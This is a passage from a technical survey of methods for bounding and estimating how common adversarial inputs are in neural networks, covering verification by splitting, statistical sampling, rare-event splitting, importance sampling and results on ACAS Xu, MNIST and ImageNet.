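The average is correct for any cuts, because after $s$ cuts each wrong input has a chance of $2^{-s}$ of still being in the box. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, the estimate exceeds $2^{\beta}$ times the true share $\rho$ with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. CountingProVe therefore divides each estimate by $2^{\beta}$, repeats the procedure $t$ times and keeps the smallest result. This result is too high only if all $t$ were too high, so

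$$\Pr[\text{lower bound} > \rho] \leq 2^{-\beta t}.$$

With the published settings, $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, this probability is $2^{-7}$, so the confidence is 99.2 per cent. Running the same program on the correct inputs and subtracting the result from 1 gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold together with at least 98.4 per cent confidence. Poor cuts widen the interval but do not invalidate it.

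The main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks built to warn aircraft of collisions and widely used as a benchmark for verifiers. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five output scores, one of which is for "clear of conflict". The network recommends the action with the lowest score. One requirement, $\phi_2$, is that "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The region is a range of flight situations rather than the neighbourhood of one input, so violations of $\phi_2$ are not strictly adversarial examples, but the mathematics is the same.

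CountingProVe took about four hours per network and gave intervals averaging 2.83 percentage points wide. It could not establish that a network had no violations. For network 3.3 it gave an interval from 0 to 2.54 per cent, whereas an ordinary verifier proved in 74 seconds that the network had none.

### Listing the safe regions

A share does not show where the errors are, which someone repairing the network needs to know. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents ε-ProVe, a program that lists the safe boxes themselves and uses sampling instead of a verifier. It draws 3,500 random inputs from a box and accepts the box as safe if the network is right on all of them. If the network is wrong on all of them, the program marks the box as unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box, up to a depth limit.

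The bound relies on a result about tolerance limits that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. If the network were wrong on more than a share $1-R$ of a box, the chance of it being right on all of $n$ random inputs would be less than $R^n$. With $R$ = 99.5 per cent and $n$ = 3,500, that chance is about one in 40 million. The sample is this large because the program accepts many boxes and all of them should meet the limit. About 1,400 samples are enough for 99.9 per cent confidence in a single box, but the same confidence in 10,000 boxes together requires about 3,200 samples per box.

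A "safe" box may therefore still contain up to 0.5 per cent errors. Marzari and colleagues checked all 252 safe boxes of one two-input network with an exact method and found errors in only two, making up 0.03 and 0.05 per cent of those boxes.

The paper also proves that the safe boxes cover at least a certain fraction of the truly safe volume, but only if no box is smaller than $1-R$ of the whole region. At $R$ = 99.5 per cent, the region can be halved about seven times before the boxes become too small. The experiments permitted up to 18 cuts, and one returned box fills less than a ten-millionth of its region. The coverage guarantee therefore does not apply to these experiments, although the guarantee about errors inside the boxes does.

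The next table compares the two approximate methods with a reference value, which is exact for the two-input network and estimated from a million random samples for the others. The ε-ProVe column gives the share of the region outside the safe boxes, so adding the permitted 0.5 per cent gives an upper bound.

| Network | Inputs | Reference | CountingProVe | Outside ε-ProVe's safe boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
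| Small test network | 2 | 20.78% (234 min) | 19.7–22.6% (42 min) | 21.50% (0.4 s) |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 0.75% (0.6 s) | 0.45–5.01% (246 min) | 2.53% (26.9 s) |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | 2.65% (0.5 s) | 2.35–5.22% (240 min) | 4.31% (23.6 s) |
| ACAS Xu 4.9 | 5 | 0.15% (0.5 s) | 0.10–2.61% (247 min) | 0.38% (4.3 s) |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 32.41% (0.6 s) | not run | 35.28% (60.6 s) |

For all 33 ACAS Xu networks that both papers tested on $\phi_2$, the sampled share lies inside CountingProVe's interval, which suggests that the method works as claimed. But sampling was far more precise. At a true share of 0.75 per cent, a million samples have a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points and take half a second. CountingProVe also gives only a probable bound, and it used samples of three million points just to place its cuts on these networks. Random sampling is the better tool when only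 an estimate of the share is needed and errors are no rarer than one in a thousand.

For network 2.1, the safe boxes found by ε-ProVe cover 97.47 per cent of the region, compared with a sampled safe share of 99.25 per cent. Marzari and colleagues report this as an underestimate of 1.8 per cent. But the boxes leave out 2.53 per cent of the region, which is more than three times the sampled violation share of 0.75 per cent.

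### Adversarial inputs of trained agents

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used splitting to study networks that learn to act by trial and error. In their simpler task, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles. The network has eight inputs, including a slightly noisy reading of the agent's position, and must never choose to move towards an adjacent obstacle. The researchers ran each trained network for about 120,000 actions without a collision. They then applied the program ProVe, which combines interval arithmetic with repeated splitting down to a precision limit, and found violations in 0.05 to 0.09 per cent of the input region.

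If even a tenth of those 120,000 actions had been uniform draws from that region, we would expect 6 to 11 errors. Ordinary runs evidently rarely reach the parts of the region that contain the errors. When the researchers started the agents near the violating inputs, the agents collided in about 1 to 2 per cent of runs.

The second task, steering a wheeled robot without a map, has 17 inputs. Violations filled 0.8 to 2.8 per cent of the region for the five networks tested. Ordinary runs ended in a collision 1 or 2 per cent of the time, but runs that began near violating inputs did so 17 to 23 per cent of the time. The errors were in different places for each network. When Corsi and colleagues started four of the networks near the violating inputs of the fifth, the collision rate stayed between 1 and 3 per cent.

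Larger networks had higher violation rates in this study. On the robot task, the average rate rose from 1.69 per cent for networks with two layers of 32 neurons to 4.59 per cent for those with six layers of 256. But each average covers only four networks, and the spread for the smallest size was 1.35 percentage points, so the trend is suggestive at best. Corsi and colleagues also report that CountingProVe gives poor estimates when the violation rate is about 1 per cent or less, and they checked such cases with ProVe or another verifier.

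### Sloping bounds and approximate preimages

Interval arithmetic bounds the margin by constants, so it can only settle whole boxes. Many newer verifiers bound it by linear functions of the input instead. In the lower left quarter of the example square, the number that enters the ReLU, $z = x_1 - x_2 + 0.25$, lies between −0.25 and 0.75. On that range, $\max(0, z)$ is at least $z$ and at most $0.75\,(z + 0.25)$, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Substituting both into the formula for the margin gives

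$$x_1 - 0.25 \;\leq\; m \;\leq\; 0.75\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 - 0.125.$$

The left side proves that the network is right wherever $x_1 \geq 0.25$, and the right side proves that it is wrong wherever $3x_1 + x_2 < 0.5$, a triangle that covers 1/24 of the square. After two cuts, the adversarial share is therefore between 4.2 and 12.5 per cent, compared with between 0 and 25 per cent using whole boxes.

The set of inputs that lead to a given output is called its preimage. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023), Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska use linear bounds to build flat-sided regions that lie entirely inside a preimage, and split the input region to fill more of the preimage. If the output is a wrong label, the volume of these regions gives a lower bound on the adversarial share. The drawback is that their volume is harder to compute than that of a box, which is the product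 of its side lengths. Computing the exact volume of a general flat-sided region is itself #P-hard.

### Bounding a probability from both sides

If some inputs are more likely than others, each box counts by its probability instead of its volume. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For independent inputs with means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, a box with sides from $a_i$ to $b_i$ has probability

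$$\prod_i \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{b_i-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_i}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_i}\right)\right],$$

where erf is the error function, a standard function for Gaussian probabilities. If the inputs are correlated, the boxes are tilted to match. The total probability of the wrong boxes is a proved lower bound on the chance of failure, and 1 minus the total probability of the correct boxes is a proved upper bound.

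Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) had already applied branch and bound, which repeatedly splits the undecided boxes and updates both bounds after each step, to this problem. Li and colleagues focus on where to split the boxes. Their program takes the undecided box with the highest probability and samples inputs in it, keeping mostly those whose outputs lie near the boundary between right and wrong. It then fits these samples with a regression tree, a statistical model that divides a region with straight cuts to separate high values from low ones. The tree's cuts define the new boxes, and CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds, tests each one. The samples affect only the position of the cuts, so the bounds are still proven.

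On nine ACAS Xu networks, the upper and lower bounds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor. For network 2-2, the chance of a violation lies between 0.8 and 7.6 per cent. A basic form of branch and bound that always halves the longest side had not finished on any of the nine after two hours. The comparison shows that well-placed cuts help, but it does not test the full method of Boetius, Leue and Sutter, because the competitor was a simplified one.

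ProbStar, an earlier program, works only for networks with ReLU neurons and tracks how each neuron turns on or off across the region. Its intervals were wider on all nine networks, but on eight of them it proved a higher minimum chance of failure. For network 2-2, its lower bound was 2.0 per cent. Since both programs prove their bounds, a user could run both and keep the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds.

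The gap widens quickly with more inputs. On a nine-input network that controls a landing rocket, Li and colleagues' program left between 8 and 65 per cent of the probability undecided, and ProbStar left between 36 and 83 per cent. This is partly by choice, because both programs ignored pieces with a probability below one in a thousand. Still, it takes at least 650 undecided boxes that small to hold 65 per cent of the probability.

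| Method | Assumed inputs | Guarantee | Most inputs handled | Width of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact splitting | uniform | proof | 2 | exact |
| CountingProVe | uniform | 99.2% confidence per bound | 10 | 2.3 to 4.8 points |
| ε-ProVe | uniform | 99.9% confidence, up to 0.5% errors in safe boxes | 22 | one-sided, 0 to 3 points from the reference |
| ProbStar | Gaussian | proof, ReLU networks only | 9 | 5 to 12 points (5 inputs), 36 to 83 (9 inputs) |
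| Probabilistic hulls | Gaussian | proof | 9 | 2 to 8 points (5 inputs), 8 to 65 (9 inputs) |

### Why splitting fails for images

For a full-size MNIST digit, halving the range of each of the 784 inputs once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$. A program can instead split only some of the inputs, but then each box keeps its full width in the others.

A simple classifier shows how little such cuts achieve. Suppose that each of 784 pixels may change by up to $r$ in either direction, and that the network errs when the changes add up to more than $48.5\,r$. If the changes are independent and uniform, this threshold is three standard deviations above the average, so about 0.13 per cent of the perturbation set is adversarial. Halving the ranges of 20 pixels produces about a million boxes. Within each box, the sum can still vary by $774\,r$ either side of its central value, compared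 with $784\,r$ in the original set. Every box therefore contains both correctly classified and misclassified inputs, and after a million calls to the verifier the bounds are still 0 and 100 per cent. Halving every pixel's range four times would let the verifier settle about half of the boxes, but there would be $2^{3136}$ of them. Random sampling would estimate the share well with 100,000 images.

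Linear bounds describe the adversarial part of the region exactly for this classifier, because its decision boundary is flat, but the volume of that part still has to be computed. In a real network, the bounds are also loose, and they get looser as the region grows.

The theory of ε-ProVe has the same weakness. If the safe part of a region consists of boxes at least $k$ times as wide as the finest permitted cut, the guaranteed coverage is $\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^d$ for $d$ inputs. With $k = 10$, this is 64 per cent for two inputs, 0.7 per cent for 22 and a fraction of about $10^{-76}$ for 784. The program did much better than its guarantee with 22 inputs, probably because the requirement depended on only a few of them. Each box was produced by at most 18 cuts, so at least four inputs kept their full range. The choice of inputs to cut matters even in low dimensions. On ACAS Xu 2.1, cutting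 inputs at random produced 22,853 safe boxes, almost ten times as many as the best strategy.

Verifiers can prove that a network classifies every image in a region correctly, or every image wrongly, as Dimitrov and colleagues did for a region of $10^{573}$ inputs. But to give useful upper and lower bounds on the adversarial share, they must produce such proofs for most of the perturbation set.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

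All of these proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers. A computer rounds after each operation, so its result depends on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic. Computed from left to right, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, because the format cannot hold $2^{53} + 1$, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next. The same image could then receive different labels on different runs, and the number of adversarial inputs would not be fixed.

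Most careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds need not contain the output of the deployed program. Verifying with higher precision does not help, because the bounds still describe the network in exact arithmetic. They also built networks whose behaviour changes with the hardware or software that runs them, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

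Rounding probably has little effect on the adversarial share of an ordinary network. If it changes the margin by at most a millionth, only inputs with a margin that close to zero can switch between adversarial and non-adversarial. In the two-input example, these fill about 0.00015 per cent of the square. Rounding is a greater risk to a claim that the share is exactly zero, because one adversarial input would refute it. A verifier can protect against this by requiring a margin larger than the possible rounding error, but that error must first be bounded. Szász and colleagues designed networks in which tiny rounding differences grow large enough to change the label.

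The alternative is to verify the program code itself, including its arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 neural network code problems, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers answered 11 per cent of the problems correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, whereas splitting requires a correct answer about the whole network for each of thousands of boxes.

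## How is the density estimated when random samples almost never hit an adversarial input?

Plain random sampling draws $n$ inputs from the perturbation set, runs the network on each and estimates the density as $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of errors. This works well at densities above one in a thousand. It also works for large images, because the accuracy of $k/n$ does not depend on the number of pixels.

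Rare errors are an obstacle. If the density $\rho$ is small, the standard error of $k/n$ is about $\sqrt{\rho/n}$, so the relative error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\rho/n}}{\rho} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\rho}}.$$

A sample of $n$ inputs is expected to contain $n\rho$ errors, where $\rho$ is the density. Estimating $\rho$ with a relative standard error of 10 per cent requires about 100 errors, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about plus or minus 20 per cent. At a density of $10^{-9}$, collecting 100 errors takes $10^{11}$ samples.

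Random samples that contain no errors still give an upper bound on the density $\rho$. The chance of finding no errors in $n$ samples is $(1-\rho)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $\rho$ is about $3/n$, so the density is below $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. By the same formula, if the density is $10^{-9}$, it takes 3 billion samples to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Finding one error determines the density only roughly, since the exact 95 per cent interval for one error in 3 billion samples runs from $8 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$.

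Whether drawing $10^{11}$ samples is practical depends on the network. Webb and colleagues drew 5 billion samples in about 20 minutes on a small image classifier, and at that rate $10^{11}$ would take less than seven hours. On a DenseNet, a deeper network with about two million parameters, 5 million samples took an hour, so $10^{11}$ would take more than two years.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) point out in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* that plain sampling works for the failure rate over a whole test set because a few fragile images dominate it. The average hides how rarely random samples hit an adversarial input for the other images. If one image in 10,000 has a density of 1 per cent and the others have $10^{-9}$, the average is $10^{-6}$, and nearly all of it comes from the one image.

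### Testing a threshold

Checking only whether the density is below some limit often lets you stop sampling early. PROVERO, the program from *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, takes a threshold $\theta$, a tolerance $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$. If the density is at most $\theta$, it returns "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the density is above $\theta+\eta$, it returns "no" with probability at least $1-\delta$. For densities in between, it may return either answer.

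The direct approach would estimate the density to within $\eta/2$ and compare it with the threshold. For $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this takes 55 million samples according to the bound in the paper. PROVERO starts with tests that need fewer samples. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and the true density is 30 per cent. The program might first test whether the density is below 3 or above 6 per cent, and then whether it is below 15 or above 25 per cent. The second test shows that the density is above 25 per cent, and therefore above the threshold. The whole procedure takes about 4,200 samples. PROVERO needs as many samples as the direct approach only when the density is close to the threshold, because it then has to narrow the gap between the two values in each test.

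The paper tests PROVERO on 33 networks for MNIST digits and five for ImageNet photographs. PROVERO reached a decision in more than 95 per cent of the digit cases and more than 98 per cent of the photograph cases. In a partial check against the verifier ERAN, PROVERO returned "yes" wherever ERAN proved that a digit had no adversarial inputs. ERAN ran out of time on all five ImageNet networks, so those results have no independent confirmation.

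The strictest setting was $\theta = 0.0001$ with $\eta = 0.001$. Because the tolerance is ten times the threshold, a "yes" supports only the claim that the density is at most 0.0011. These tests took about 80,000 samples on average. A standard exact binomial test would give the same two guarantees with 11,000 samples, by returning "yes" if at most four are errors. *Get Global Guarantees* also bases its robustness measure on exact tests, on the grounds that approximations can overlook adversarial inputs and overstate robustness.

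The result of a sampling test also depends on its perturbation set. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, note that PROVERO does not keep its samples within the valid range of pixel values. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are exactly black, and a random change makes about half of them darker than black, so almost every sample is an invalid image. Downing and Bultan's own program can move such values back to the limit. This finds more errors but makes the sampling uneven, so the share of errors among the samples no longer estimates the density.

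No test based on plain sampling escapes the cost of the $3/n$ rule, however cleverly the program chooses its questions.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues avoid this problem with adaptive multilevel splitting, a refinement of a method that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for particle physics. The method uses the network's scores to measure how close each input is to being misclassified. Let $s(x)$ be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so that $x$ is adversarial when $s(x) \geq 0$ (counting ties as errors).

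The program draws, say, 10,000 random inputs, called particles, and keeps the tenth with the highest $s$. The lowest value of $s$ among these survivors becomes the first level. The program then replaces the discarded particles with copies of the survivors and moves every particle by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the perturbation set or takes $s$ below the level. If this works, the result is 10,000 fresh random inputs from the part of the set above the first level. The program repeats the process with these inputs until the level reaches zero.

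The estimated density is the product of the shares. If the program keeps a tenth of the particles in each of six rounds and then finds that 3,200 of the 10,000 particles are adversarial, the estimate is $0.1^6 \times 0.32 = 3.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

For a density of $10^{-9}$, the ideal case has nine levels with a share of 0.1 each. With $N$ independent particles, the estimate of one share has a relative variance of $(1-0.1)/(0.1N) = 9/N$. For a product of independent estimates, these variances approximately add up:

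$$9 \times \frac{9}{N} = \frac{81}{N}.$$

A relative error of 10 per cent means a relative variance of 0.01, which requires $N = 8{,}100$. This assumes the levels are fixed in advance, but choosing them from the particles gives about the same error when $N$ is large.

Moving the particles takes most of the computation. With 1,000 steps per particle after each of the first eight levels, the network runs about 65 million times, 1,500 times fewer than the $10^{11}$ runs of plain sampling. The advantage grows as errors get rarer. Estimating a density of $10^{-18}$ takes twice as many levels and particles, and so four times the computation, whereas plain sampling would need a billion times as much.

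In practice the particles are not independent, because the roughly ten copies of each survivor start in the same place. If the copies stayed so close together that they always passed or failed the next level as a group, 8,100 particles would give only as much information as 810 independent ones from the second level on. The relative variance would rise to $9/N + 8 \times 90/N = 729/N$, and the relative error from 10 to 30 per cent. Getting back to 10 per cent would take nine times as many particles. This calculation still ignores dependence between particles with a common ancestor that persists from one level to later ones. The formula for independent particles leaves out all of these effects, so the safest way to measure the error is to repeat the whole procedure with new random draws and compare the results.

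### What splitting found

Webb and colleagues first tried the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had shown that the network can violate 172 of its 500 requirements. Splitting with 10,000 particles and 1,000 steps per level found violations of all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling, with 10 billion samples per requirement, missed the eight rarest violations. A splitting run typically took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

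The exact verifiers only established whether violations exist. To check the density estimates, Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling at densities down to about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, where 10 billion samples contain about 3,000 errors. The two methods agreed closely. The eight violations that plain sampling missed have no second estimate, and we only know that each density is probably below $3 \times 10^{-10}$.

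In theory, keeping half of the particles at each level instead of a tenth lowers the variance. In the experiments, it biased the estimates for rarer violations, probably because it takes more levels and each one adds a little error from particles that have not moved far enough. On networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour photographs), splitting matched plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible. For MNIST, 250 steps per level gave acceptable results, but the larger CIFAR-10 images needed more steps to reach the same accuracy.

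Random steps are a slow way to explore an image with thousands of pixels. Tit and colleagues let the gradient guide them, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. Standard software computes it for roughly the cost of two extra runs of the network. Since gradients do not work well with hard cut-offs, their method replaces the levels with smooth weights. Let $V(x)$ be the amount by which $s(x)$ falls short of zero, or zero if $x$ is adversarial. Each input gets a weight of $e^{-\beta V(x)}$. At $\beta = 0$, all inputs count equally, and as $\beta$ grows, only adversarial inputs keep their weight. The program raises $\beta$ in stages and multiplies the average changes in weight:

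$$\rho = \prod_k \mathbb{E}_{\beta_k}\left[e^{-(\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k)V(x)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\beta_k}$ is the average over inputs drawn according to the weights at stage $k$, and the last $\beta$ is infinite.

Tit and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier, whose density can be calculated with a formula. When the density was $10^{-6}$, methods with and without gradients differed little in accuracy once they had enough computation, but at $10^{-12}$ the gradient methods were clearly more accurate. The next table gives their results for real networks, each for a single image with uniform random noise on every pixel.

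| Network | Noise per pixel | Estimated density | Result of Webb and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 200 neurons | ±0.15 | $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$ | agrees with 500 or more steps per level, far too low with few |
| MNIST, same network | ±0.18 | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | approaches the estimate as steps increase |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | ±0.13 | $3.2 \times 10^{-11}$ | too low, especially with few steps |
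| ResNet18, ImageNet | ±0.01 | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | zero |

Raising the noise on the digit by a fifth made errors about 600 million times as common, so a density means little without the exact size of the perturbation set. The last two rows cannot be used to rank the two ImageNet networks, because both the images and the noise differ.

The true values of these densities are unknown. The reference value for the digits comes from a long run of the gradient method itself, with 4,096 particles and 200 repetitions. The older method gives a similar value when run for enough steps, which supports the reference. The ResNet18 figure has no such support, but plain sampling could check it. At a density of $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, 300 million samples would contain about three errors on average. At 0.003 seconds per sample, the speed reported for PROVERO on ImageNet networks, this would take about ten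 days on one graphics processor.

Splitting can also test whether a network is robust around an input. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) accept the network as robust if the estimated probability of failure is below a critical level, and they prove guarantees that hold for a finite number of particles. The guarantees for the gradient method hold only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

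### Sampling where the errors are

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that produces many errors, then corrects for the bias. If $p$ is the distribution of interest, each error counts with the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat\rho_p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is Gaussian noise around the original and the decision boundary is flat and six standard deviations away, the density is about $10^{-9}$. If we centre the same noise on the nearest point of the boundary, half of the samples are errors, and we need about 690 samples for a relative error of 10 per cent, compared with $10^{11}$ for plain sampling.

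Importance sampling requires knowing where the errors are. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) find them with adversarial attacks, which are programs that search for an adversarial input close to the original. They report accurate estimates for several networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but note that their method depends on the attack working well and cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

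The estimate can be far too low if the attack misses the nearest boundary. If the Gaussian example had a second flat boundary on the opposite side of the original, only five standard deviations away, the true density would be $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. If the attack found only the farther boundary, the samples would cluster there, and the chance of one landing beyond the nearer boundary would be about $10^{-28}$. The program would report $10^{-9}$ with a relative error of 10 per cent, despite missing more than 99 per cent of the adversarial density.

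The obvious remedy is to sample around several points, one for each part of the boundary that comes close to the original. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a search for such points on an MNIST network with only two layers of 20 neurons, where their number turned out to be huge. However, a flat boundary six standard deviations away adds only 1/290 as much to the density as one five away, so a program can drop distant points unless there are a great many of them.

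Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose a safer way to choose where to sample. Their algorithm first proves bounds on the network's outputs to find regions that together contain every violation, then samples within those regions. For large images, however, the bounds are often so loose that the regions cover the whole perturbation set, and the method reduces to plain sampling.

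Importance sampling can be unreliable in high dimensions even when the attack finds the right place. The weight of a sample is a product over all pixels, so small mismatches between $p$ and $q$ multiply. If $q$ spreads each pixel 10 per cent more widely than $p$ does, the number of samples needed rises by a factor of about 160,000 for 784 pixels and $10^{20}$ for 3,072 colour values. A few samples with very large weights then dominate the estimate. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) gives this sensitivity to outliers as one of its main objections to importance sampling.

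Levy and colleagues' method, RoMA, instead extrapolates from ordinary samples. It perturbs an input at random a few thousand times and records the network's confidence in the runner-up label each time. It then fits a normal curve to these values, transforming them first if they fail a normality test, and uses the curve to calculate the probability of an error. On small networks, RoMA's results were within 1 per cent of those from Marzari and colleagues' exact splitting algorithm. On ACAS Xu networks, RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact algorithm did not finish in 24 hours.

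Agreement to within 1 per cent supports the method for common errors but is little evidence that it is accurate for a density of $10^{-9}$. A thousand samples from a normal distribution rarely include any more than about three or four standard deviations from the mean, so the test of normality cannot check the curve at six. If one input in 10,000 lies in a pocket where the network fails, 1,000 random samples will all miss it about nine times out of ten. The curve fitted to those samples might then give a density of $10^{-9}$ when the true density is $10^{-4}$.

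### How the estimates go wrong

Nearly all of these faults make the density look smaller than it is. Arief, Cen and colleagues, who work on the safety of autonomous vehicles, warn that when failures are rare, estimates can seriously understate the risk in ways that are hard to detect.

Like importance sampling, splitting can miss a separate region. Suppose the density is $10^{-9}$ and nine tenths of it lies in a region that, at an early level, holds only one in 50,000 of the remaining inputs. With 8,100 particles, a run has a 15 per cent chance of placing any particle there. The other 85 per cent of runs return about $10^{-10}$. The runs that reach the region return about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ on average, so the mean over many runs is correct. But with only ten runs, there is a 20 per cent chance that all of them miss the region and return similar estimates, about ten times too low.

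The usual sign of this fault is one run with an estimate far above the others, and discarding that run as an outlier is a mistake. Another sign is that an attack finds an adversarial input labelled, say, 7 when all the final particles are labelled 9. Averaging logarithms hides the problem. If half of the runs return $10^{-7}$ and half return $10^{-11}$, the mean is $5 \times 10^{-8}$, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to $10^{-9}$. Tit and colleagues plot mean logarithms, so some of the underestimation in their comparison reflects the spread of the older method's results. They treat such underestimates as a symptom of high variance.

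When mixing is poor, the particles have not moved far enough from their parents, so they explore too little of the space above the current level and find few higher scores. The next level is then only slightly higher than the last, and the program multiplies by one tenth more times than it should before it reaches an error, which makes the estimate too low. The user can detect this by doubling the number of steps and checking whether the estimate rises, but not from an estimate at a single setting. On the MNIST digit with noise of ±0.15, the estimate kept rising until there were about 500 steps per level, whereas the gradient method needed about ten.

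Splitting also assumes that inputs with higher scores lie closer to the errors. A trojan attack can break this assumption. A trigger of 30 black-and-white pixels appears in one image out of $2^{30}$, so it gives a density of about $10^{-9}$. If the network's scores react only when the trigger is complete, an image with 29 of the 30 pixels ranks no higher than one with 15, and the selection leads the particles elsewhere. The levels then rise by smaller and smaller amounts without reaching zero, while the estimate falls tenfold at each step. A network with no adversarial inputs produces the same pattern. One way to test for this failure is to plant a trigger of known density in a copy of the network and check whether the method recovers that density.

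A program in this state would never stop, so Webb and colleagues make it return zero once the running estimate falls below a floor. In one of their experiments, the floor was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. A positive result is reliable evidence that adversarial inputs exist, because the program has found some. A zero only means that the running estimate fell below the floor, and poor mixing or misleading scores can push it there even when the true density is far higher. This may have happened on ResNet18, where the older method returned zero even with many particles and steps.

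## Are adversarial inputs isolated points or large regions?

An adversarial density of $10^{-9}$ could come from one connected region or from many tiny regions scattered through the perturbation set. Early researchers disagreed about which to expect. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found an adversarial example near every image they tried, but random noise rarely produced one. On MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, carefully chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons misclassify every training digit. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues therefore described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" and suggested that they might be dense in the input space, like the rational numbers.

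In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) describe a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative. It is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational number (a fraction of whole numbers). A number drawn at random from an interval is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier would pass any random test. But rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, so every input would have adversarial examples just as close. Tanay and Griffin ask why training would produce such a strange rule.

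The comparison cannot literally hold for a network whose scores vary continuously, because every input on which one label scores strictly highest is surrounded by inputs with the same label. A weaker version of the conjecture could still be true, since the regions where a wrong label scores highest might be tiny and widely scattered.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that adversarial examples fill broad regions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so its decision boundary is flat and all its errors for a given image lie on the far side. Any change that moves the image far enough towards the boundary causes an error, whatever else it does to the image. The change to each pixel can be small because the effects add up. If each of $n$ pixel values changes by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction and the weights have an average size of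 $w$, the score changes by $\varepsilon w n$. They proposed that ordinary networks behave much like linear classifiers. When they gradually strengthened one change to an image of a 4, the network misclassified it over a long, unbroken range of strengths.

A flat boundary also explains why random noise so rarely causes errors. A change of 0.058 in each of 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of about 1.6. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel is longer, about 2.8, but very little of it points toward the boundary. Its standard deviation in that direction is only 0.1, so crossing the boundary would take a draw 16 standard deviations from the mean. The noise experiment is therefore equally consistent with a broad adversarial region and with scattered pockets.

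A clearer test of the two views is whether adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. In the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for a network with two layers of 200 neurons fooled one with two layers of 100 about 20 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues tested examples made for a deep network on a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. Broad regions of error could easily overlap between separately trained classifiers, which would be unlikely to share isolated errors.

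### Adding noise to adversarial images

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested the size of adversarial regions by adding noise to adversarial images. If a region is tiny, even faint noise should change the label. They used two classifiers for MNIST digits, one linear and one convolutional (a network that applies the same small filters all over the image), and OverFeat, a large convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images. The noise had a variance between 1/32 and 32 times that of the original distortion, and they drew it at random 100 times per image at each level.

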